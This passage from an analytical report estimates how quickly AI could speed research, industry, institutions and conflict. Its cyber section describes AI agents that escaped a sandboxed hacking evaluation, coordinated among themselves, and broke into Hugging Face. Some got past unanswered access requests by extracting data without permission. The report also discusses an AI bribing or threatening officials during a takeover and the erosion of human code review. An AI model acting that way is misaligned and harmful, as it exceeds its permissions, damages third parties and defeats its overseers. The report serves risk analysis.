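where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). With computing power fixed, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| Elasticity | 100 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Unlimited thinking |
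|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, this is the same as the speed-up formula for a decision cycle in which deciding takes half the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that applied to AI research, even unlimited thinking would make progress only about six times faster.

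Forethought expects the elasticity to be higher in AI research than in the wider economy, probably between 0.83 and 1. Estimates for the wider economy mostly describe the period soon after a change, before firms have reorganised their work to suit it. They also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. And they measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.

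Forethought also argues that better algorithms can let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If training the same model takes half the computing power, the laboratory can run twice as many. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips could support fell over the previous ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This answer is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers and the total supply of chips both grew during those years, which may have made up for the loss.

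Forethought also doubts that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold, because a laboratory with unlimited superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn from smaller ones. This is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and sceptics could accept a lower maximum.

The disagreement matters more as the amount of thinking increases, as the table shows. With 100 times as much thinking, research goes 6 times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10 times faster at 1. With a million times as much, it goes 24 times faster at 0.83 and 1,000 times faster at 1. A shortage of computing power might therefore do little to stop an intelligence explosion at the start but a lot to limit how far it goes.

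Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a large explosion, in which better algorithms produce, in under a year, the same gain as training with 100,000 times the computing power. That is about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks. If each step required a new two-month training run, only six would fit in a year, and each would have to bring a sevenfold improvement. The likelihood of such an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether small, quick experiments can replace large runs.

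### How fast industry could copy itself

If AI systems also controlled robots, they could build more laboratories, factories and power plants. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses three phases of such growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. The paper also discusses the case that industry could double in size every week.

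Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts by estimating how fast the economy could grow with today's methods of production if robots and computers did all the work and every industry reinvested everything it made. Binder combines the American government's tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others with data on the buildings and machines each industry uses, and finds that physical output could double about once a year.

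Robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Growth depends mainly on how long all the other machines and buildings take to produce copies of themselves. If people consumed half of the output, output would double about every 20 months.

The start would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. These estimates all assume AI that can do any job a person can, which Binder doesn't think is close.

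Construction delays also slow growth, by an amount that depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. The third part of Binder's series uses a simple model in which machines produce new machines at a rate *r*, and each new machine takes *w* years to enter service. The machines entering service today come from the smaller economy of *w* years ago, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gw*)

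With *r* at 0.8 a year, close to Binder's estimate, and then at ten times that rate, the economy doubles in:

| Delay before a machine enters service | *r* = 0.8 a year | *r* = 8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

Machines that are ten times as productive make the economy grow ten times faster if there are no delays, but less than three times faster if there is a two-year delay. An AI that invented much better machines would therefore gain a lot more if it could also put them to work sooner.

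Binder thinks that existing technology could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. A fast-growing economy has little use for a machine that lasts 30 years, so it could build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. With cheap robot labour, it could also go back to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. This estimate is less reliable than the one-year figure because part of it depends on how much cheaper each type of equipment could be, and Binder took those numbers from the AI model Claude, without measurements to support them.

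*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates how fast energy production could grow with better technology. In an economy powered by today's solar plants, replacing the generating equipment would take about 1.6 years of its output. Much of the material in a solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. Binder calculates that lightweight panels designed to last a year, together with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could repay the energy used to make them in about ten days. With the factories included, energy production could double in a few weeks.

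At that pace, a few days of transport and waiting between factories would add more delay than the manufacturing itself. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it covers only energy. Binder acknowledges that robots and chips, which need longer supply chains, could slow growth more.

Readers of the series made this their main objection. One commenter on Part 1 expected production of the most advanced chips to be the bottleneck, and doubted that the industry could easily double its output every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the necessary equipment, so the economy could expand chip production early to make up for the longer delays. The commenter answered that more spending may not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Another reader thought ordinary chips would be easier to scale up than those that need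 the most advanced printing machines. A third cited computer memory as an example of a shortage.

The objection exposes a weakness in the method, because an industry's total purchases can't show whether its growth depends on one component that few firms know how to make. Binder conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. Precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, are such a component. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that their supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. The report also finds that production of all kinds of robots has been doubling about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open.

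Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of full automation. Based on Epoch AI's figures, production would have to double about ten times, or once every five months, to reach 20 million a year in four years. That may be possible while the robot industry is tiny and can take over factories and suppliers from car makers. But it is more than seven times the current pace, and a shortage of a single part could delay it.

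A faster physical economy would also make a lead more valuable. If output doubles every year, a project that starts a month before its rivals has only about 6% more factories than they do at any given time. If output doubles every two weeks, it has four times as many.

### From order to delivery

The savings from removing different delays don't simply add up. Suppose a company is building a factory that takes 18 months to construct and can't run without a new transformer. It orders the transformer on the first day, but the supplier has a three-year backlog. Once the factory is running, its first goods take two weeks to make and 12 days to cross an ocean.

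| Step | Usual pace | No backlog and Tesla's building speed | Binder's assumptions for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the transformer | 39 months | 3 months | 3 months or less |
| Building the factory at the same time | 18 months | 5.5 months | 3 months |
| Making the first goods | 14 days | 14 days | 5 days |
| Shipping them 10,000 km | 12 days | 12 days | 4 to 9 days |
| **Total** | **40 months** | **6.4 months** | **about 3.5 months** |

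Removing the backlog alone would cut the total to 19 months, because construction would then be on the critical path. Building at Tesla's speed as well would make the project about six times faster than usual, with no new technology. Under Binder's assumptions for advanced AI, with construction at the optimistic end of his range, it would be nearly twice as fast again. In both of the faster cases, the company never has to wait for a permit.

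## How long organisations, regulators and courts take

Few companies could build a factory without permits, and an applicant who thinks faster doesn't make officials grant them sooner. Software companies show most clearly what happens when AI speeds up one step in an organisation. AI now writes much of their code, but people still do much of the work that follows.

### Software companies after AI sped up coding

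A programmer who changes a company's software usually sends the change to colleagues as a *pull request*. A colleague reads the code, sometimes asks for corrections, and approves it. The programmer then *merges* the change into the product. If it causes problems, someone can *revert* it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit its developers' use of AI tools. Its records cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

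| | Before the announcement | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, but AI may not explain the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their preferred estimate was that AI had increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

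The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Based on these figures, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People reviewed carefully at much the same rate as before, and most of the extra pull requests received no human review.

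Pull requests that did get a careful review took longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth needed at least 63 hours from the first saved code to merging. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones reached reviewers only about 3% sooner after the first saved code, then spent about 20% longer in review. The company's developers produced many more changes, but individual changes weren't finished sooner.

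Code quality doesn't seem to have fallen sharply. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that take months to appear or that nobody has noticed, which is a serious limitation when people read less of the code. The company was unusually keen on AI, so most other companies have probably gained less.

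Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and two kinds of agent, one that works alongside the developer and one that works alone. The combined effects shrink at each step towards a finished product:

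| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This slightly overstates the gap, because agents that work alone add to commits but can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%.

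Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete results to estimate how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. In their model, each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the previous step produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

(0.75*A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, far below the 0.83 to 1 that Forethought expects for AI research. However large *A* becomes, a single step can produce at most 1.59 times as much as before. After the five steps from lines of code to releases, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, probably because they also do some of the work at later steps.

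The researchers call this exercise suggestive because they fitted two numbers to five results and assumed every step works the same way. Forethought's objection to estimates for the wider economy also applies here, since firms have had little time to reorganise around the new tools.

Measurements of the gain also vary. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US, but that this had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. They published their data in January 2026, before the months in which He and colleagues saw the highest output.

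### Reviewers, weak products or busy users

Waiting for reviewers explains some of the lost gain. He and colleagues timed the queue directly, but it didn't hold back the company's output for long because managers could let changes bypass it. Demirer and colleagues didn't time any queues, but inferred that people were the bottleneck from how the gains shrink. Less valuable work could produce the same pattern. If AI makes it easy to start projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, commits rise but releases may not, even if no reviewer is involved.

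The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used each month's new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in the first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. A shortage of reviewers can't explain why use didn't rise, because an app that people can download has already passed every review.

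The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that the extra apps are worthless. If the number of apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps than before still find a small audience. But neither faster coding nor faster code review will give users more time for apps.

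### How long drugs, permits, lawsuits and laws take

In the US, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 usually takes several months, phase 2 takes several months to two years, and phase 3 takes one to four years. For a new type of drug, the FDA then does a 60-day initial check and aims to decide whether to approve the drug within the following ten months, or six months if it has priority.

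Biology sets part of this time. A trial of a painkiller can show results in hours, while a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks has to run until some of the patients have had one. Much of the rest is spent recruiting patients. If a trial needs 3,000 patients and its hospitals enrol 100 a month, enrolment takes two and a half years, but with ten times as many hospitals it might take three months. The law requires a wait of only 30 days before a first trial, so that the FDA can check the plan.

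The final review of a drug is mostly deliberation, which the FDA can shorten. In June 2025 it announced a scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months. But even if the FDA decided instantly, a drug that had spent six years in trials would reach patients only about a year sooner.

Environmental permits vary more in how long they take. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), American federal agencies must consider the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Manitius, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of review. Types of projects that rarely do significant harm get an exclusion, which takes days or weeks. An intermediate assessment has a legal limit of one year. The most demanding review is a full environmental impact statement. The median statement finished in 2024 had taken 2.2 years, 28% less than in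 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

Only about 1% of reviews are full statements, as the Council on Environmental Quality noted when it released these figures. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay, but acknowledges that some reviews take more than ten years. An AI that needed a federal permit might therefore wait from a few days to a decade, depending on the project and its location.

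The official figures don't divide the 2.2 years into thinking and waiting. Under the national rules that applied until 2025, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft, and the agency had to wait another 30 days after the final version before deciding. These minimum periods add up to less than a tenth of the total. Biologists may also have to wait for the right season, for example to survey a plant that flowers only in spring. Most of the remaining time probably goes to studies, drafting, negotiations between agencies and waiting for busy staff. AI could speed up the drafting, but the developer may still have to wait for the same official to read the draft.

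Congress has set a time limit for environmental impact statements, which agencies should now generally finish within two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*. C3 News Magazine reports that 39% of statements completed since Congress set this limit in 2023 have met it, compared with 29% before. The two years start when the agency publishes its notice of intent, so an agency that does more of the work beforehand will record a shorter time even if it finishes no sooner.

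Lawsuits spend even more of their time in queues. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* gives a median duration of 15.6 months for the 355,243 civil cases that federal courts closed in the year to September 2025. One district in northern Florida raises that median because it closed 148,428 cases, probably almost all from one mass lawsuit over military earplugs, at a median of nearly four years. In most other districts, the median was between five and ten months. Only 1,462 cases nationwide ended at trial, and their median was 30.7 months.

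Under the same federal rules of procedure, the median case that went to trial took 17.1 months in southern Florida and 51.7 in Manhattan's federal district. Tata (2026), in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*, also ranks southern Florida as the fastest, at 16.4 months. U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*, which leaves out trials before magistrates (junior judges), gives 21.8 months for the same court, so the exact ranking depends on what one counts. Manhattan hears many complicated financial cases, which explains some of the difference, but people there are unlikely to need three times as long to make decisions.

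The rules set short deadlines. A defendant usually has 21 days to answer a complaint, and each side has 30 days to respond to a request for documents. Most trials last days or weeks. The rest of the 30 months goes to gathering evidence, arguing over it and waiting for a judge who has hundreds of other cases. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* for the year to June 2026 shows 125,478 civil cases more than three years old, or 26.2% of those pending.

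Major laws can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law took effect on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and the member states' governments needed until June 2023 to settle their own positions. They spent some of those two years deliberating and bargaining, but much of the time waiting for committees and scheduled votes. Their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of almost continuous talks. Legal review, translation and formal votes took most of the next seven months, followed by a 20-day wait after publication. As adopted, the law gave companies another two years before most of its rules applied.

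Members of the US Congress introduced the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which set the two-year limit on impact statements, on 29 May 2023. The president signed it five days later, two days before the Treasury expected to run out of money to pay the government's bills. Party leaders had negotiated for weeks beforehand, but a deadline that everyone believed in removed almost all of the waiting between formal steps.

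### From a virus's genome to a vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of a process that usually takes years and took months. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, designed its vaccine with government scientists as soon as Chinese researchers had published the virus's genetic sequence:

| Date | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Researchers publish the sequence | 0 |
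| 13 January | Moderna and the government scientists settle the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for a trial | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives an injection | 65 |
| 27 July | The phase 3 trial begins | 198 |
| 22 October | The trial reaches 30,000 volunteers | 285 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first results on protection | 310 |
| 30 November | Moderna asks the FDA for emergency authorisation | 324 |
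| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 342 |

Design took two days out of 342, or 0.6% of the time. Instant design would have moved the vaccine's delivery from 18 December to 16 December.

The design was this quick because scientists had done most of the thinking years earlier. While working on MERS, a related virus, they had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best prepares the immune system. Moderna already had a way to turn a genetic sequence into a vaccine. A faster thinker could have contributed more before 2020 than in January 2020, much as the coach in Pan and colleagues' experiments helped by preparing advice between games.

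Moderna and the government saved time mostly by overlapping steps that normally happen one after another. Scientists tested the vaccine in animals while the first human trial was under way. Phase 2 began in May, before anyone had published the phase 1 results, and phase 3 began before phase 2 had finished. The government also paid for millions of doses before knowing whether the vaccine worked. Companies don't normally take that risk, because they have to throw the doses away if the trial fails.

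Enrolling 30,000 volunteers took 87 days, which shows how much money and public interest can speed up recruitment. The FDA's review took 18 days instead of the usual eight to twelve months, because its staff had looked at much of the evidence as it arrived and because an emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval. Full approval followed in January 2022.

Other waits were harder to shorten. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and researchers counted only infections that began at least two weeks after that, to give the body time to respond. They then had to wait for people to catch the virus. The first results came from 95 infections, only 5 of them in vaccinated people. If less of the virus had been circulating, the same evidence would have taken longer to collect.

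The FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, to look for side effects. Even if all 30,000 had received their first injection on 27 July, the follow-up after their second dose would have lasted until late October. Instant enrolment could therefore have saved about five weeks at most.

In principle, researchers could have avoided the wait for natural infections by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Supporters proposed such *challenge trials* in 2020, and British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021. The trials would have needed a safe dose of the virus and would have provided little evidence about older people, who were at too much risk to take part. Even so, the wait was partly a choice about which evidence to accept and which risks to allow. The month between doses was closer to a biological limit,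 although scientists could have tested a shorter gap.

Regulators with similar data also moved at different speeds. Britain authorised another COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA did. Both countries faced the same virus, so the difference came from how their regulators organised their reviews.

### Institutions that acted within hours or days

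On 11 September 2001, a second hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. About 40 minutes later, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the US to land, the first time it had given such an order. About 4,500 planes were in the air, and the last landed shortly after midday. The order took more than two hours to carry out, longer than officials had taken to decide on it.

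Banks can fail almost as quickly. On Thursday, 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday, and by Sunday evening the federal government had promised to cover every deposit, including amounts above the usual $250,000 insurance limit. The promise needed two-thirds majorities on the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the approval of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president first. Officials had to finish before banks opened on Monday.

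The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that its supervisors had failed to recognise how vulnerable the bank was and had been slow to make it fix the problems they found. The government responded in a weekend, but the danger had been growing for more than a year. The danger from an AI can likewise grow if defenders who expect to act quickly need an obvious crisis before they start.

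Courts can also act quickly. On 8 December 2000, the Florida Supreme Court ordered a recount of votes in the presidential election. The US Supreme Court stopped the recount the next day, heard arguments on 11 December and ruled on 12 December. The case took four days, while the median federal civil trial now takes 30.7 months. The justices could decide quickly partly because the facts needed little investigation and the lawyers had already argued related cases for a month. They also put the case ahead of everything else, which a court can't do for every case.

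These examples are biased towards success, because people remember emergencies in which somebody acted. In early February 2020, the American government sent out COVID-19 test kits that often gave unusable results. Other laboratories could have made their own tests, but declaring an emergency had slowed that process by requiring them to get the FDA's authorisation first. The FDA relaxed this requirement only on 29 February, about three weeks after laboratories had reported the problem.

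In the three successful cases, somebody already had the legal power to act, and the action was mostly an order, a promise or a ruling. The government could guarantee deposits over a weekend because it didn't have to build anything. If stopping an AI required a new law, a treaty or the replacement of millions of computers, the same officials might need much longer.

### Who can change the pace

People could shorten many of these waits by making a different decision, but few of the people affected have the authority to do it:

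| Wait | What mainly sets it | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| The body's response to a vaccine | Biology | Nobody, for a given vaccine and dose |
| Infections in a vaccine trial | The spread of the virus and the type of trial | Regulators and ethics committees, by allowing challenge trials |
| Recruitment of volunteers | The number of clinics and willing patients | Companies and governments, by paying for more clinics |
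| Review of a new drug | Staff, evidence and official targets | The FDA's leaders, or Congress |
| A federal environmental review | Law, agency practice and staff | Congress and the heads of agencies |
| A trial date | Crowded court calendars and the parties' preparation | Judges, or Congress by creating more judgeships |
| Review of a company's code | Company policy and reviewers' time | Managers |

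An AI can't shorten any of these waits just by thinking faster, but one that could persuade, bribe or threaten the right person might remove several of them. A permit that usually takes two years to get is therefore less fixed than the month between two doses of a vaccine. It would delay an AI planning a takeover by two years only if the officials kept to their usual pace and the AI couldn't find a way around them.

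Some delays produce information or give people a chance to object, so an institution that removes them may act faster but become less able to notice a mistake. Two months of follow-up after a vaccination can reveal side effects that nobody predicted, and a careful review of a pull request can catch a fault that the tests missed.

The people in charge may remove these delays without any pressure from an AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers wanted more output, reviewers couldn't keep up, and within months AI was reviewing more of the code than people were. If other organisations do the same, human review will slow AI systems less as their output grows, and people will have fewer chances to catch an AI doing something they wouldn't have approved.

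## Cases from conflict: cyber attacks and AI-assisted targeting

In a conflict, each side can use the time the other spends noticing a problem or deciding what to do. The best-known theory of how speed wins conflicts comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned military strategist, who developed his ideas in briefings from the 1970s onward.

### Boyd's decision cycle and its critics

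Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the *OODA loop*. Orienting means using training and experience to make sense of what one sees, and Boyd considered it the most important step. A side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent changes the situation before the opponent has responded to the previous change. The opponent keeps acting on outdated information, and its mistakes add up until it can't respond coherently.

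One of Boyd's examples was air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, yet F-86 pilots won most of their fights. Boyd credited the F-86's better view from the cockpit and its powered controls, which let pilots switch between manoeuvres faster. Many of the American pilots were also better trained, so we can't tell from this example how much the faster decision cycle contributed.

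A fighter plane responds within a second or two, so deciding takes up much of the cycle. Critics of Boyd reply that armies spend most of a war moving, or waiting for supplies and for governments to decide. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition took five and a half months to assemble its forces and win political support before it began bombing. It bombed for five and a half weeks, then won the ground war in 100 hours. The ground war took up about 2% of the time from invasion to ceasefire, so faster decisions during it could hardly have ended the war sooner.

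Boyd's admirers cite the same 100 hours as a success for his theory, because the coalition moved too fast for Iraqi commanders to respond. Both views can be right, because speed may determine who wins a battle even when transport and politics determine how soon it can start.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A cyber attack is closer in pace to a dogfight than to a war, because the attacker's commands usually take effect within seconds and the attacker soon sees whether they worked.

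In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of security exercises, on a system that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents looked for ways to cheat. Most of the times given below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the last action comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, in which the Italian technology company noze summarizes Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

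| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to the agents' activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff investigate an outage and find that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own code on a Hugging Face server |
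| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrator access across several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies find evidence that they are investigating the same attack |
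| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents went from running code on one server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out 46 hours after they first ran code, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July because Hugging Face also counts the agents' preparations. By that count, the agents spent longer finding a way in than taking over the servers.

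Waiting for people delayed the agents only briefly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 10 July several agents asked for access to private datasets. A few got it, but others received no reply. Early the next morning, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers without permission, so the others no longer needed replies to their requests.

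METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on a message board the agents had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By noze's account, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, or about five a minute. The total is only about 25 actions per attacking agent over the whole period. Hugging Face's records probably miss much of what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems, but the attack's pace seems to have depended more on the number of agents than on how fast each one thought.

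Most of the actions failed, as Forlini notes. In a network, an attacker can try thousands of things at once and learn almost immediately which ones worked. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm if nobody responds to it, but an alert defender could have responded to these failures in ways that set the attacker back.

### Why the defenders were slow

The longest delay came before the attack started. Two weeks before the agents ran any code at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert, traced it to the agents and let the test continue. An internal team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had the information and the power to stop the test but misjudged the danger,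 so making the same decision faster would not have helped.

Hugging Face's systems also raised alarms during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them in time because the system hadn't marked them as serious enough. The takeover happened over a weekend, from Saturday to Monday. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

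AI helped the defenders as well. Hugging Face detected the attack by using language models to sort alerts, and it later used language models to analyse the attackers' actions. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. The safety rules of the commercial models it tried first blocked much of this work because they did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to an openly available model running on its own computers.

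Even a prompt response left the agents time to work. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff replaced the compromised service in about five and a half hours. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents got back on the internet through another weakness. On 19 July, staff stopped the tests about five and a half hours after an alert. In those hours, the agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and took control of more of OpenAI's systems. One of them finished its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

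The attack might have gone further if it had not lost most of its participants early. METR found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than 36 hours before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which. Its staff spent six days at OpenAI and read most of the records using AI tools that they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR said it noted any important removals.

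### Slow detection and slow repairs

Another case from the same summer went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. A human intruder working at an ordinary pace would also have had weeks to act before anyone noticed, so the agents' speed gave them no obvious advantage.

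The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI can complete a long cyber attack without human help. The test requires 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the network, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that an AI can carry out the whole sequence, but it doesn't show whether an AI can finish before an alert defender responds.

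Defenders often leave known weaknesses open for weeks. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches examined flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as devices that let staff connect from home. Organisations had fully fixed only 54% of these flaws, and the median fix took 32 days. Attackers have become faster. Mandiant, which sells protection against such attacks, estimated that the average time between a fix becoming available and attackers exploiting the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023.

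Installing an update may take minutes, but companies first test whether it breaks anything, then wait for a time when they can switch the system off without too much disruption. Some software makers also release fixes on a schedule. Microsoft publishes most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. A defender who thinks faster can shorten the testing, but still needs permission to interrupt the business.

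A simple calculation shows how such delays affect the value of an attacker's speed. Suppose an attack takes 20 hours, the attacker moves on to a new victim after each success, and all the defenders fix the weakness at the same moment. The attacker can complete this many attacks first:

| Time until the defenders respond | Attack takes 20 hours | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
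| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 13 hours | 0 | 6 | 65 |
| 46 hours | 2 | 23 | 230 |
| 32 days | 38 | 384 | 3,840 |

Only the fastest attacker succeeds if the defenders respond within an hour, but even the slowest succeeds if they take 32 days. With the slower response, speed is unnecessary for breaking into any single company, but it determines how many companies the attacker can reach. Thinking a hundred times faster then adds about 3,800 victims, compared with 5 when the defenders respond within an hour. Slow human response can therefore make an attacker's speed more valuable, even though a slow environment usually makes speed less valuable to those acting in it.

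The table assumes that every step of the attack becomes faster and that one success doesn't warn the next victim. An attacker could get the same increase by running a hundred copies at ordinary speed. Defenders also gain a great deal from speed. Against the attacker that is ten times faster, cutting the response from 32 days to 13 hours reduces victims from 384 to 6.

### Finding targets faster

An army that wants to strike a target has to find it, check what it is, choose a weapon, get approval, strike, and assess the damage. AI systems can speed up the early steps by searching images and other intelligence for likely targets and suggesting which unit should attack.

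The American army's 18th Airborne Corps has practised AI-assisted targeting with the Maven Smart System, software built mainly by Palantir. Emelia Probasco, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it could match the work of more than 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Bloomberg reported the same year that an operator could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. The staffing comparison is between exercises and a war fought two decades earlier, when other technology was also worse, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

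Armies at war have claimed even larger gains. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that they had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. By his account, Israel attacked about half of them. The developers of GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns targets to artillery, claim that it cut the time between finding a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one. Neither country has released the records outsiders would need to check these claims.

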